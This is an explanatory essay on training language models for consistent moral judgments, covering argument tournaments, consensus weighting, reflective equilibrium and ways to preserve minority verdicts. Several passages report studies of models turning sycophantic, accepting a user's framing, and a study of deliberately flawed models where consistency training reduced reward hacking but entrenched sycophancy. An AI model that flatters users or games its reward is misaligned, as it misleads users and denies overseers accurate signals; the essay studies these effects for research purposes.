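The reward depends on argument quality, so a better argument for "wrong" can win even when six of the eight answers say "permissible". Training could favor "wrong" when the prompt assigns Kantian ethics and "permissible" when it assigns utilitarianism. The reward does not depend on whether the model gives the same verdict when the options are reordered, so any gain in this consistency is a side effect.

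The model was a reasonable judge of arguments at the start. It had a stable preference in about two thirds of 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, and 78.5% of those preferences matched human ratings. Agreement was close to chance when people barely preferred one argument and reached 93.3% when they strongly preferred one.

The researchers then tested moral judgment on other material. They compared the trained model with the original, which they ran both without examples and with four worked examples in its prompt. Some examples were random, and others targeted the behavior that each test measures.

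| Measure | Original | After the tournament | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Flips on clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | no matched test | no matched test |

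Moral sycophancy means siding with whoever tells the story, which leads a model to contradict itself when each party to the same conflict gives its own account. Training halved the contradictions from reordering the options but barely changed those from switching the narrator.

The fables, where the model had to pick the accepted moral from five choices, come closest to an independent standard. Accuracy on them fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). The evidence on framing is weaker because the model scored its own replies. When a separate 31B model scored them, the share that accepted the user's framing rose from 54.3% before training to 58.6% after. The model's own scores changed in the same direction but gave different rates.

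Training also made the model use "must" and "should" more often and words such as "because" and "though" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to take the easiest available premise, the one the user supplied. If a doctor writes that the truth would only be cruel to a dying patient, such a model might reach a firm verdict without questioning that claim. However, the trained model recognized ambiguity in 19.1% of the ambiguous scenarios, up from 16.0%.

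The model became less consistent, however, at judging pairs of human arguments. Reversing the order of a pair changed its preference in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9% before.

Two ablations, each changing one feature of the experiment, gave a similar overall result. In one, training also adjusted the hidden reasoning, and in the other, computer-generated dilemmas replaced those from novels. Flip rates in both stayed within about one percentage point of the main run, but sycophancy was 3.7 points higher with the reasoning included and 4.6 points higher with generated dilemmas. Including the reasoning recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables, while acceptance of the user's framing rose by a further 5.8 points.

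Flip rates on ambiguous scenarios are easy to lower. Random examples in the prompt lowered them more than the tournament did, even as the model became far more willing to accept the user's framing. On the 587 clear scenarios, random examples raised the flip rate from 1.2% to 4.4% and the number the model called irresolvable from 5 to 103. Targeted examples reduced sycophancy substantially, but the model still called 32 clear scenarios irresolvable.

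De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each version once. No person rated the trained model's arguments, and because the model always judged itself, the experiment can't separate the effect of self-judgment from that of rewarding argument quality. The results show that consistency can rise without validity improving, but it remains unclear whether a direct reward for consistency would have the same effect or whether larger models would respond the same way.

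### Which verdict survives

On 680 ambiguous scenarios, a fall from 14.3% to 6.6% means about 97 flips before training and 45 after. The study does not report which verdict the model settled on in the scenarios that stopped flipping, and no published study of moral consistency training appears to have tracked this. Researchers could do so by sampling each scenario many times in both orders before training, recording the more frequent verdict, and checking how often the model kept it after training.

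Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence is indirect. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should reward relations between replies, such as equivalence, logical entailment or agreement on norms, instead of scoring each reply separately. The proposal adds a consistency score to an ordinary training objective, which can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. A score for agreement is the same whichever of two conflicting verdicts the replies agree on, but the penalty can favor the verdict that the original model was more likely to give.

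For example, a model might answer "permissible" with probability 0.9 under one wording and "wrong" with probability 0.7 under another. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, making both answers "permissible" with certainty gives a penalty of −log 0.9 − log 0.3 = 1.31. Making both "wrong" gives −log 0.1 − log 0.7 = 2.66. The penalty is smaller for the verdict the model gave more confidently, so this common safeguard against unwanted changes would favor the model's initial lean.

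Developers can also decide in advance whether to change a model's stated rules or its verdicts. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that its stated rules matched its behavior. "Explanation training" adjusts the rule to fit the behavior, and "behavior training" does the reverse. If a model's stated rule is that doctors must never deceive patients, but it approves of the lie to the dying patient, explanation training would soften the rule and behavior training would change the verdict.

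The method scores candidate rules by comparing them with a single reference reply, the one with the highest probability under the current model. When it scores behavior, it chooses a reference rule in the same way. The developer therefore decides whether to change the rule or the verdict on the case, but the model's probabilities determine the reference it must match. In the doctor example, explanation training would fit the rule to "permissible" and ignore the "wrong" verdict in 40% of replies, much as a hard pseudo-label does.

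Pres and colleagues tested this on requests that a model should sometimes refuse. After explanation training, another model that read the stated rules predicted refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. Behavior training reduced failures on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without substantially increasing refusals of harmless ones. This outside standard confirmed that changing the behavior to match the rule improved it, but people disagree much less about refusing harmful requests than about how to settle the doctor's case.

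Consistency training can also strengthen a model's existing flaws. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, created 108 models with deliberate flaws and applied seven consistency methods to them. The best methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task) in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. Sycophancy in this test meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

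Africa and Mani propose that consistency training tends to remove behavior that changes under small perturbations and to reinforce stable behavior. They also prove that when a method samples several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, unwanted behavior becomes more common if it is more likely among higher-scoring replies, and rarer if it is less likely among them. The increase grows with the number of samples.

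The same condition applies to moral verdicts. In the earlier example of reasoning about fear and trust, selecting by confidence in the verdict would favor "wrong", the minority judgment. However, Africa and Mani found that training on the model's own replies without any selection accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults. A minority verdict that appears under only some wordings might disappear in the same way, even if it depends on a morally relevant detail that those wordings emphasize.

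### Making a consensus the target

In the methods above, one model supplies the material for its own training. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, instead combine the judgments of several models into a consensus, which is the explicit training target for models that deviate from it. They say that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and that their framework emphasizes "coherence over correctness".

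A language model wrote neutral summaries of 42,501 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Each participating model then scored how acceptable the behavior in each conflict was, from 0 to 1, under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

Reliability weighting estimates how each model usually scores cases that the consensus accepts and cases that it rejects, rather than giving every model one vote. It assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1. The method starts with rough guesses for the averages and spreads, uses them to calculate the probability that each case is acceptable, and then uses those probabilities to improve the averages and spreads. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

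The same score can therefore count differently depending on which model gives it. With the values that Yuan and colleagues estimated for a group of four models, a score of 0.45 has these effects:

| Model | Average when accepted | Average when rejected | Effect of a score of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.658 | 0.418 | 3.3 to 1 for rejection |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.571 | 0.373 | 1.3 to 1 for rejection |
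| GPT-3.5 | 0.546 | 0.274 | 1.5 to 1 for acceptance |

GPT-3.5 usually gives low scores, so 0.45 is fairly high for that model. If GPT-4o-mini gives a case 0.70 and the other three models, including Llama-2-13B, give it 0.45, a vote with the midpoint as the cutoff would reject the behavior three to one. Reliability weighting, starting from even odds, instead gives a probability of about 0.88 that the behavior is acceptable.

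A minority of models can therefore outweigh the majority, but only if its scores clearly separate accepted from rejected cases. The method derives those two groups from the models' own scores, without an outside standard, so a model that correctly disagrees with all the others would look unreliable. The calculation also multiplies the evidence from each model as if the models' errors were independent, which earlier results on shared errors make doubtful.

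Weighting does protect the consensus from arbitrary scores. When Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave random scores of 0 or 1, a simple average tracked the fake model's scores more closely than any real model's, while the weighted consensus hardly changed.

To bring a deviating model closer to the consensus, the researchers add new tokens for a moral theory, such as "deontology", and train only the tokens' internal representations and a small output layer. The loss penalizes distance from the consensus probabilities and large drift from the tokens' original meaning. Because the target is a probability, training can preserve a 60/40 split in the consensus.

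They measured agreement with the F1 score, which balances how many of a model's "acceptable" verdicts match the consensus against how many of the consensus's "acceptable" verdicts the model also gives. In each group, they trained the model shown:

| Models in the consensus | Model trained | Deontology before and after | Utilitarianism before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku | Llama-2-13B | 37.7 → 59.0 | 41.6 → 49.8 |
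| The same models plus Moonshot | Llama-2-13B | 38.8 → 44.9 | 40.8 → 46.7 |
| Four versions of Llama | Llama-2-7B | 39.8 → 37.9 | 43.1 → 39.1 |

Yuan and colleagues blame the failure in the last group on weak agreement among the four Llama models. They suggest that when training succeeds, the consensus probably contains coherent moral knowledge. But training can also succeed when the consensus is a shared mistake, because a mistake can form a pattern that the model can learn. The method identifies models that disagree with the others, but somebody still has to examine their reasons to judge whether the disagreement has merit.

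### Consistency as a sign of competence

Consistency might accompany good judgment often enough to be useful, even if it is no guarantee. Caspar Oesterheld proposes it as a measure of philosophical competence, and perhaps eventually as a training target. People who disagree about whether insects are conscious can still agree that a model should answer two versions of that question the same way. They can also agree on how answers to different questions should fit together. For example, if a theory of rational choice implies a certain decision, a model should be at least as confident in the decision as in the theory.

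Oesterheld tested the idea on a dataset in which models rate critiques on conceptual topics. He made 398 reworded critiques and sampled 20 to 40 ratings for each wording. For average ratings x̄ and ȳ of the two wordings, he measured inconsistency as

[(x̄ − ȳ)² − (Var(X) + Var(Y)) / n] / V,

where Var(X) and Var(Y) are the variances of the ratings for each wording, n is the number of samples per wording, and V is the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. The subtraction removes the difference that random sampling would produce by itself. Dividing by V prevents a model from looking consistent merely because it gives every critique nearly the same rating.

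Unlike a flip rate based on single replies, this measure does not penalize a model for splitting its verdicts in the same proportions under both wordings. If a model answers "permissible" 60% of the time under each, its expected inconsistency is zero, and training on the measure would not directly push the model to drop the minority verdict. But as Oesterheld acknowledges, a model could improve its score by becoming more extreme, because more ratings near 0 and 1 increase V.

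He compared each model's inconsistency with how often it ranked pairs of critiques in the wrong order, a measure that does not depend on the model's own consistency. A positive correlation means that more consistent models also tended to rank critiques more accurately.

| Comparison | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models, with one outlier removed | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| The same models with the outlier | 0.19 | 0.30 |
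| GPT-5 Nano with 116 prompt and temperature settings | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with 105 settings | 0.03 | 0.78 |

General ability could explain the correlation between models, since more capable models may be better at both tasks. However, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. The experiment with GPT-5 Nano is more informative because the model stays the same, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranking errors. Choosing the most consistent prompt also applies much weaker pressure than training, which could raise consistency without changing competence. The tournament results are a reason to expect this outcome on moral questions.

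### How people reduce their own inconsistencies

People also judge equivalent cases differently, and they can reconsider. *Fallible but improvable* reports a 2026 experiment in which 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and then rated them again. In the first round, 62% of pairs received two different ratings. For the second round, the researchers showed some participants the cases on separate screens and others both cases of a pair together. A third group also saw the cases together, but first had to say whether their own earlier ratings were consistent. The pairs that had started out inconsistent changed as follows:

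| Second round | Less inconsistent | Fully consistent | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 56% | 38% | 37% |
| Same screen | 68% | 52% | 25% |
| Same screen after a consistency question | 66% | 51% | 29% |

The "less inconsistent" column includes the pairs that became fully consistent. On average, participants reduced their total inconsistency by 23% with separate screens, 38% with a shared screen and 48% with the added question. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. People who openly recognized an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but many did not, and others reduced inconsistencies they had not recognized.

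A person who sees both cases together can look for a relevant difference before changing either judgment. A flip test shows the model only one version at a time, so it cannot make this comparison. The human participants could also keep both judgments if they thought the cases differed, whereas a model rewarded for agreement gets no credit for doing so.

The researchers describe reconsideration as a way for people to improve their judgments. That is plausible when two cases really are equivalent, since at least one of two conflicting ratings must be wrong. But the researchers don't report which rating people changed. Someone who gave one lie a 2 and an equivalent lie a 5 could settle on 2, 5 or a number in between for both, and any of these outcomes would count as fully consistent.

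## Whether initial confidence should settle a moral conflict

A person who finds that two of her moral judgments conflict might reasonably keep the one she is surer of. If that is sound, a training method that keeps a model's more confident verdict may not be at fault. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with reflective equilibrium, because that method has to start from judgments people already hold.

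### Considered judgments

John Rawls, the political philosopher who made reflective equilibrium famous, limited the process to considered judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people make these judgments when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. They know the relevant facts, are not scared or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer. Rawls also let people discard judgments they made with hesitation.

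Confidence that someone reaches under these conditions has some claim to be evidence, because the conditions rule out many ordinary causes of error. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives another reason to respect initial judgments. If people could drop them freely, they could make their views coherent by ignoring whatever didn't fit. She therefore favors keeping initially credible judgments unless there is a good reason to give them up. Rawls's example of a firm judgment was Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong. If an elegant theory conflicted with that judgment, most people would conclude that the theory was wrong.

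*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes Rawls's confidence requirement as having little or no doubt that a judgment is better than the alternatives. Someone who would call the lie in the doctor question permissible 60% of the time has plenty of doubt, so neither verdict would count as considered. She would have to leave the case open until she had principles that her surer judgments supported. The requirement therefore resembles a strict confidence threshold and does not support settling a divided question by majority vote.

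Philosophers who accept the method disagree even about the confidence threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right views who feels some pull toward equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. A confidence requirement would exclude the judgments most likely to improve that person's outlook. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, likewise argue that filtering out hesitant judgments can lose valuable ones and make the method less able to revise people's beliefs. They would admit all judgments and sort them during the process.

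### A formal model of the process

How much protection should an initial judgment get? Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turn this into a number. Their simulated agent has commitments, which are the statements it accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. It alternates between choosing the best theory for its commitments and the best commitments for its theory, until neither changes. "Best" means the highest value of

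Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Each measure has a maximum of 1:

- Account is 1 − (d/N)², where N is the number of questions under discussion. The distance d grows by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the agent has no view.
- Systematicity is 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m is the number of statements that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
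- Faithfulness is 1 − (l/N)², where l is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

Their test cases use seven statements without any content, two of which can serve as general principles. To give them a moral reading, let one principle be "Doctors must never deceive anyone" (honesty) and the other "Doctors must always spare patients distress" (comfort). The other five statements then relate to the principles as follows:

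| Statement | Honesty | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor must not falsify a record | Implies it | Silent |
| A doctor must not lie to a dying patient about her prognosis | Implies it | Implies the opposite |
| A doctor must not invent a frightening diagnosis | Implies it | Implies it |
| A doctor should tell a nervous patient that a painful procedure won't hurt | Implies the opposite | Implies it |
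| A doctor should stay with a frightened patient | Silent | Implies it |

Suppose the agent starts with the comfort principle and the first three statements. Comfort contradicts its judgment about the dying patient. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness), the agent gives up comfort and adopts honesty, because honesty implies all three judgments. Every commitment counts equally, so confidence has no influence here. The judgment about the dying patient survives because it fits with more of the agent's other commitments than comfort does.

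The result depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Giving up comfort lowers faithfulness by (1/7)², or 1/49. Keeping comfort as a commitment, alongside a theory that contradicts it, lowers account by the same amount. If faithfulness weighs more than account, the highest-scoring state keeps both comfort and the verdict it contradicts, so strong loyalty to initial judgments can leave the contradiction in place.

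In another case, the agent starts with the first three statements, the opposite of the fourth, and the fifth. These judgments don't contradict one another. Honesty implies all of them except that a doctor should stay with a frightened patient. The formulas allow three ways of handling the exception, and each lowers one measure by 1/49:

| What happens to the fifth judgment | Measure that falls | Scores highest when |
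|---|---|---|
| The agent drops it | Faithfulness | Faithfulness has the smallest weight |
| The agent keeps it without a principle to explain it | Account | Account has the smallest weight |
| The agent makes it a second principle | Systematicity | Systematicity has the smallest weight |

With the original weights, the agent drops the judgment that a doctor should stay with a frightened patient. Nothing contradicts that judgment, and most people would think it a good one. It disappears because the agent's only principle doesn't cover it.

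The outcome can also depend on chance. If the agent starts by accepting all five statements in the first table, it forbids lying to the dying patient and approves of the white lie to the nervous one. These views are consistent, but neither principle fits them all, and the agent ends up replacing them with a simpler view. Two final states score equally well, and one is chosen at random. In one, the agent adopts the honesty principle, reverses its verdict on the nervous patient and drops the judgment about staying with a frightened patient. In the other, it adopts the comfort principle, reverses its verdict on the dying patient and drops the rule against falsifying records.

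Beisbart and colleagues left out degrees of confidence to keep the model simple, but they note that a realistic agent would use them when deciding what to give up, and that adding them would be straightforward. If faithfulness weighted the loss of each judgment by the agent's confidence in it, the agent in the first case, with the original weights, would still give up the comfort principle unless that principle counted about 1.9 times as much as each of the other judgments. Above that level, the agent would keep comfort as a commitment, but its theory would still be honesty, because switching to comfort would mean losing two of its other judgments. Confidence would then be one consideration among several, whereas it alone determines a hard pseudo-label.

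The model does not determine what the weights should be. Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) later simulated four versions of the model under many conditions. The results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of statements that the researchers could not draw general conclusions about the versions' performance. Anyone who defends a training method by appealing to reflective equilibrium therefore has to explain how much an initial judgment should count, and why.

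### Three objections to trusting confidence

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had shown why a person's initial confidence in a moral belief should correspond to its credibility. If it doesn't, adjusting the beliefs until they cohere may produce only a coherent fiction. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium answer that people using it also test their judgments against rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They argue that a view that survives these tests has more support than one nobody has examined. They add that filtering out bad judgments beforehand would require moral and epistemic criteria that themselves need defending.

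This reply works much better for a person than for a model in self-training. Majority voting and entropy minimization add no new arguments or background theories. They resemble the narrow version of the method, which fits principles to existing judgments with only small changes. Rawls did not endorse that version. A model that generates arguments and trains on the better ones comes closer to the wide version if its judgments of the arguments are sound.

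Peter Singer objects to trusting some confident moral judgments because of where they come from. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five, but acceptable to throw a switch that diverts the trolley so it kills one person instead. In brain-imaging experiments, areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing. Singer suggests that humans evolved this reaction when violence was possible only at close range, long before anyone could kill by throwing a switch. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. If he is right, people's extra confidence about the footbridge is not evidence that pushing is worse than diverting the trolley.

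Defenders can accept all of this and revise the judgment, treating Singer's explanation as one more background theory. People who find it convincing should then trust their reaction less. Defenders can also point out that Singer relies on a moral judgment when he says that the age of a method of killing doesn't matter, so his argument uses some confident judgments to discredit others. Singer complains that a method that can accommodate every criticism is nearly vacuous. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon concedes much of this but replies that the method does rule out the idea that any class of judgments is justified, or worthless, before the process begins.

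Whatever its merits against Rawls, the objection is useful when applied to language models, because explaining where a leaning came from can discredit it. If a model favors "permissible" because that option was listed first, its confidence is not evidence about that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which professional philosophers were also susceptible to order and framing effects, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them. But someone who learns about such an effect can try to correct for it, whereas a vote among a model's replies repeats the effect if the options were in the same order each time.

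Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that a flawless application of reflective equilibrium can still lead to unreasonable results. According to Rechnitzer and Schmidt, Kelly and McGrath imagine someone who calmly and confidently believes that morality requires occasional random killing. This belief could count as a considered judgment, and it could survive if the person adjusted everything else to fit it. Kelly and McGrath contrast this with science, where the best methods would correct someone who began with baseless assumptions about fruit flies. They conclude that the starting judgments must already have some positive support, which reflective equilibrium cannot supply.

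The formal model supports them in one respect. An agent that starts with a single terrible principle and accepts exactly what follows from it scores perfectly on account, systematicity and faithfulness, so it has no reason to change anything.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that real inquiry is far more demanding. A person who endorsed random killing would also have beliefs about suffering, fairness and other people's reasons, and would have to reconcile the principle with all of them. They think the principle would be extremely unlikely to survive, and they argue that the bare possibility does not discredit the method. This is persuasive for bizarre judgments, which conflict with almost everything else a person or a model accepts. It is less persuasive for a common prejudice. If the training text contains many related judgments that express the same prejudice, they support one another, and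 making the whole set coherent may mean revising the few judgments that conflict with them.

### A person's confidence and a model's probability

Some of Rawls's conditions seem easy for a language model to meet, because it has learned from a great deal of relevant text, does not get frightened, and has no money at stake. But training can distort its answers in comparable ways, for example by making it side with whoever tells the story. According to Rechnitzer and Schmidt, Rawls also accepted stability over time as a sign of confidence. A verdict that changes when the options are reordered would fail that test.

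The larger difference is that a person's certainty after reflection is at least partly a response to reasons, while a model's probability may instead reflect how often a view appeared in its training text. In Betz and Richardson's simulated societies, for instance, models' confidence roughly followed the share of authors who held a view. If many authors thought carefully and independently about lying to dying patients, their agreement would be some evidence, as Condorcet's theorem implies. But the text may contain one argument that a thousand people copied, and a view can be rare in writing because the people who hold it write little.

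When people disagree on a moral question, a model's probabilities may not even reflect how common each view is. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares models with people on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, with an average of 32 human judgments for each. To make models less likely to repeat remembered verdicts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell the dilemmas without the forum's jargon and discarded the ones it still recognized. For each dilemma, they sampled as many replies from each model as there were human judgments and compared the share of model replies that called the behavior acceptable with the share of human judgments that did.

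Models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the share of the GPT models' answers favoring a given verdict differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. If people split 50/50, a model with that gap would give one verdict 84% of the time. It would look confident, but its confidence would not reflect a strong human majority, and no one has shown that it reflects a better argument.

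Earlier results show that confident predictions are often right on questions with clear answers, and the same may hold for uncontroversial moral questions. But the analogy between a model's confidence and considered judgment is weakest on contested questions, where a training method would rely on it most. Researchers could test the analogy with small models trained from scratch. They could repeat a view more often in one model's training text without adding new arguments for it, and give another model better arguments for the view without changing how often it appears. If only repetition raised confidence, a model's confidence would be a poor substitute for the kind Rawls had in mind.

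### What depends on whether there are moral truths

If there are moral truths, a model's more confident verdict is preferable only to the extent that confidence predicts truth. Suppose verdicts the model gives 60% of the time are right 60% of the time. "Permissible" is then the best single guess about the dying patient, but training that raises its probability to 99% doesn't make it right any more often. The model's expected cross-entropy loss on such questions rises from 0.67 to 1.85, because it is now nearly certain and still wrong four times in ten. Someone who believes in moral truth and trusts the model's initial confidence therefore has reason to act on the more probable verdict, but not to train the model to be more confident in it.

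If no moral truths hold independently of what people think, the more confident verdict cannot be false by contradicting one. Rawls once called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" and did not rest it on objective moral truths. On views of this kind, a moral judgment may be correct because people would accept it after full reflection. Initial confidence is still only where reflection starts, and training that strengthens it beforehand makes that reflection harder. Even people who deny that any verdict is better supported than another may object to absorption on political grounds, since millions of users could receive one side of a dispute as though nobody held the other.

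The third possibility is that several verdicts are reasonable. Scanlon argues that when two people reach conflicting equilibria and neither has made a worse decision along the way, we should accept pluralism and treat both views as justified. Such cases may be common. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community whose members each reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for them to converge on a small number of shared ones. If real communities are similar, supporters of a lasting minority verdict may have thought as carefully as everyone else. Removing their verdict would then be a loss even if the surviving one is defensible, and a 60/40 split would describe two reasonable positions instead of one uncertain answer.

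### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can avoid choosing between conflicting judgments by giving the model a distribution as its target. If 60% of a panel call the lie permissible, the target is 0.6 for permissible and 0.4 for impermissible. This is much like an unsharpened soft pseudo-label, except that the numbers come from people.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests a related idea by changing only the prompt. The researchers sorted the values that people and models mentioned in their reasons into 60 categories. For each topic, such as family or money, they estimated how often people appeal to each value. They then sampled a separate value profile for each of the model's replies. One profile might give most weight to honesty and some to autonomy, and the next might favor compassion. The model judged the dilemma in light of its profile, which contained no information about people's verdicts.

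Before this, the best baseline combined the replies of several different models. The method compares with it as follows:

| Average gap between model and human verdicts | Best baseline | With value profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | 22 points | 8 points |
| Dilemmas with little agreement | 31 points | 5 points |
| 300 new dilemmas | 24 points | 11 points |

The 64.3% improvement that the researchers report comes from the first row. It means that the gap shrank by nearly two thirds, but it does not measure how many verdicts were right. The 54.2% improvement on new dilemmas is the better guide to future performance, because the researchers had not used those dilemmas to build the set of values. The models' reasons also became more varied. Their ten most common values had made up 81.6% of those they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people, and the profiles lowered the models' figure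 to 51.3%.

The largest gains came where people disagreed most, so the models could evidently produce the minority verdicts and the reasons for them, though they had rarely done so unprompted. But the method doesn't change the model's parameters, so later training by majority vote could remove the variety again.

A model that matches the distribution of human judgments also reproduces any bias in them. These judgments came from a single English-speaking forum, and the researchers warn that they probably reflect Western norms. If 30% of the forum's users were prejudiced against someone in a dilemma, a perfectly aligned model would express that prejudice 30% of the time. Matching human disagreement preserves minority verdicts and majority voting removes them, in both cases regardless of merit.

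In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) track the values behind each judgment. They group human judgments by the similarity of the reasons people gave, by an established list of values, or by social background. Their classifier learns a set of numbers for each group and adds it to the numbers that represent the text, so its answer to the same question can differ by group. Besides the usual loss for each judgment, training penalizes the gap between a group's average prediction and the average of its actual judgments.

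Conditioning a model on values addresses a weakness of using a single distribution. Suppose two thirds of the people who judge the doctor's case put compassion first, and 85% of them say "permissible", while only 10% of the remaining third, who put honesty first, agree. The overall share is 60%. A model that predicts 0.6 for everybody matches the overall share but misrepresents both groups. A value-conditioned model can learn 0.85 for one group and 0.10 for the other, and its predictions can show that the disagreement follows from a difference in values.

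Parappan and Henao tested the approach on judgments about toxic conversations, the safety of generated images, preferences between chatbot replies, and value reasoning. The value reasoning test used a dataset with about 31,000 situations and 218,000 judgments. They report that the approach preserved minority viewpoints better than earlier methods, but some can still get lost. The penalty compares averages over all of a group's cases, so an opposite error in another case can offset an error about the dying patient, and only the ordinary loss on individual judgments discourages this. An unusual view within a group can also disappear into the group's average. Someone also has to choose the groups, and that choice largely determines whose disagreements the model will represent.

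Both methods get their targets or profiles from people, so the premise that moral training takes its targets from the model does not apply to them. Using people's judgments costs money, because developers have to collect many per question, ideally with reasons, and update them as views change.

### When the system has to act

A doctor deciding whether to tell her patient the truth can't act on a probability of 0.6. A system that advises her or acts for her needs a rule for turning probabilities into a choice, and every available rule has a drawback.

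The system could sample a verdict, which would let both views influence some decisions, but two doctors with identical cases could then get opposite advice by chance. It could always give the majority verdict, which is predictable, but then the minority verdict would never affect a decision. It could also ask the doctor about her values and answer accordingly. This respects her outlook, but it comes close to telling her what she wants to hear, and the patient may have different values.

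In a conversation, a model can describe the disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* includes a version that merges several value profiles into one reply. In a test, 100 participants preferred these replies to ordinary ones 51.6% of the time and rated them as more pluralistic and about as clear and useful. The overall preference is small, but the result suggests that presenting several perspectives need not make advice worse. The doctor still has to decide what to say to her patient, and an automated system that writes to patients would have to make that decision itself.

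Another rule weighs the verdicts by what is at stake. Suppose that lying when it is wrong to lie is three times as bad as causing distress when a lie would have been permissible. With a 60/40 split, lying has an expected badness of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and telling the truth has an expected badness of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The system should recommend telling the truth, even though "permissible" is the majority verdict. If self-training has already moved the split to 99/1, the values become 0.03 and 0.99, and the system should recommend lying under the same rule.

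A system can therefore act decisively even if training preserves the minority judgment, and some sensible rules need that judgment's original probability. The three-to-one ratio is a moral claim that needs defending. But a developer who doubts it can change one number, which is much easier than restoring a verdict the model has almost stopped giving.
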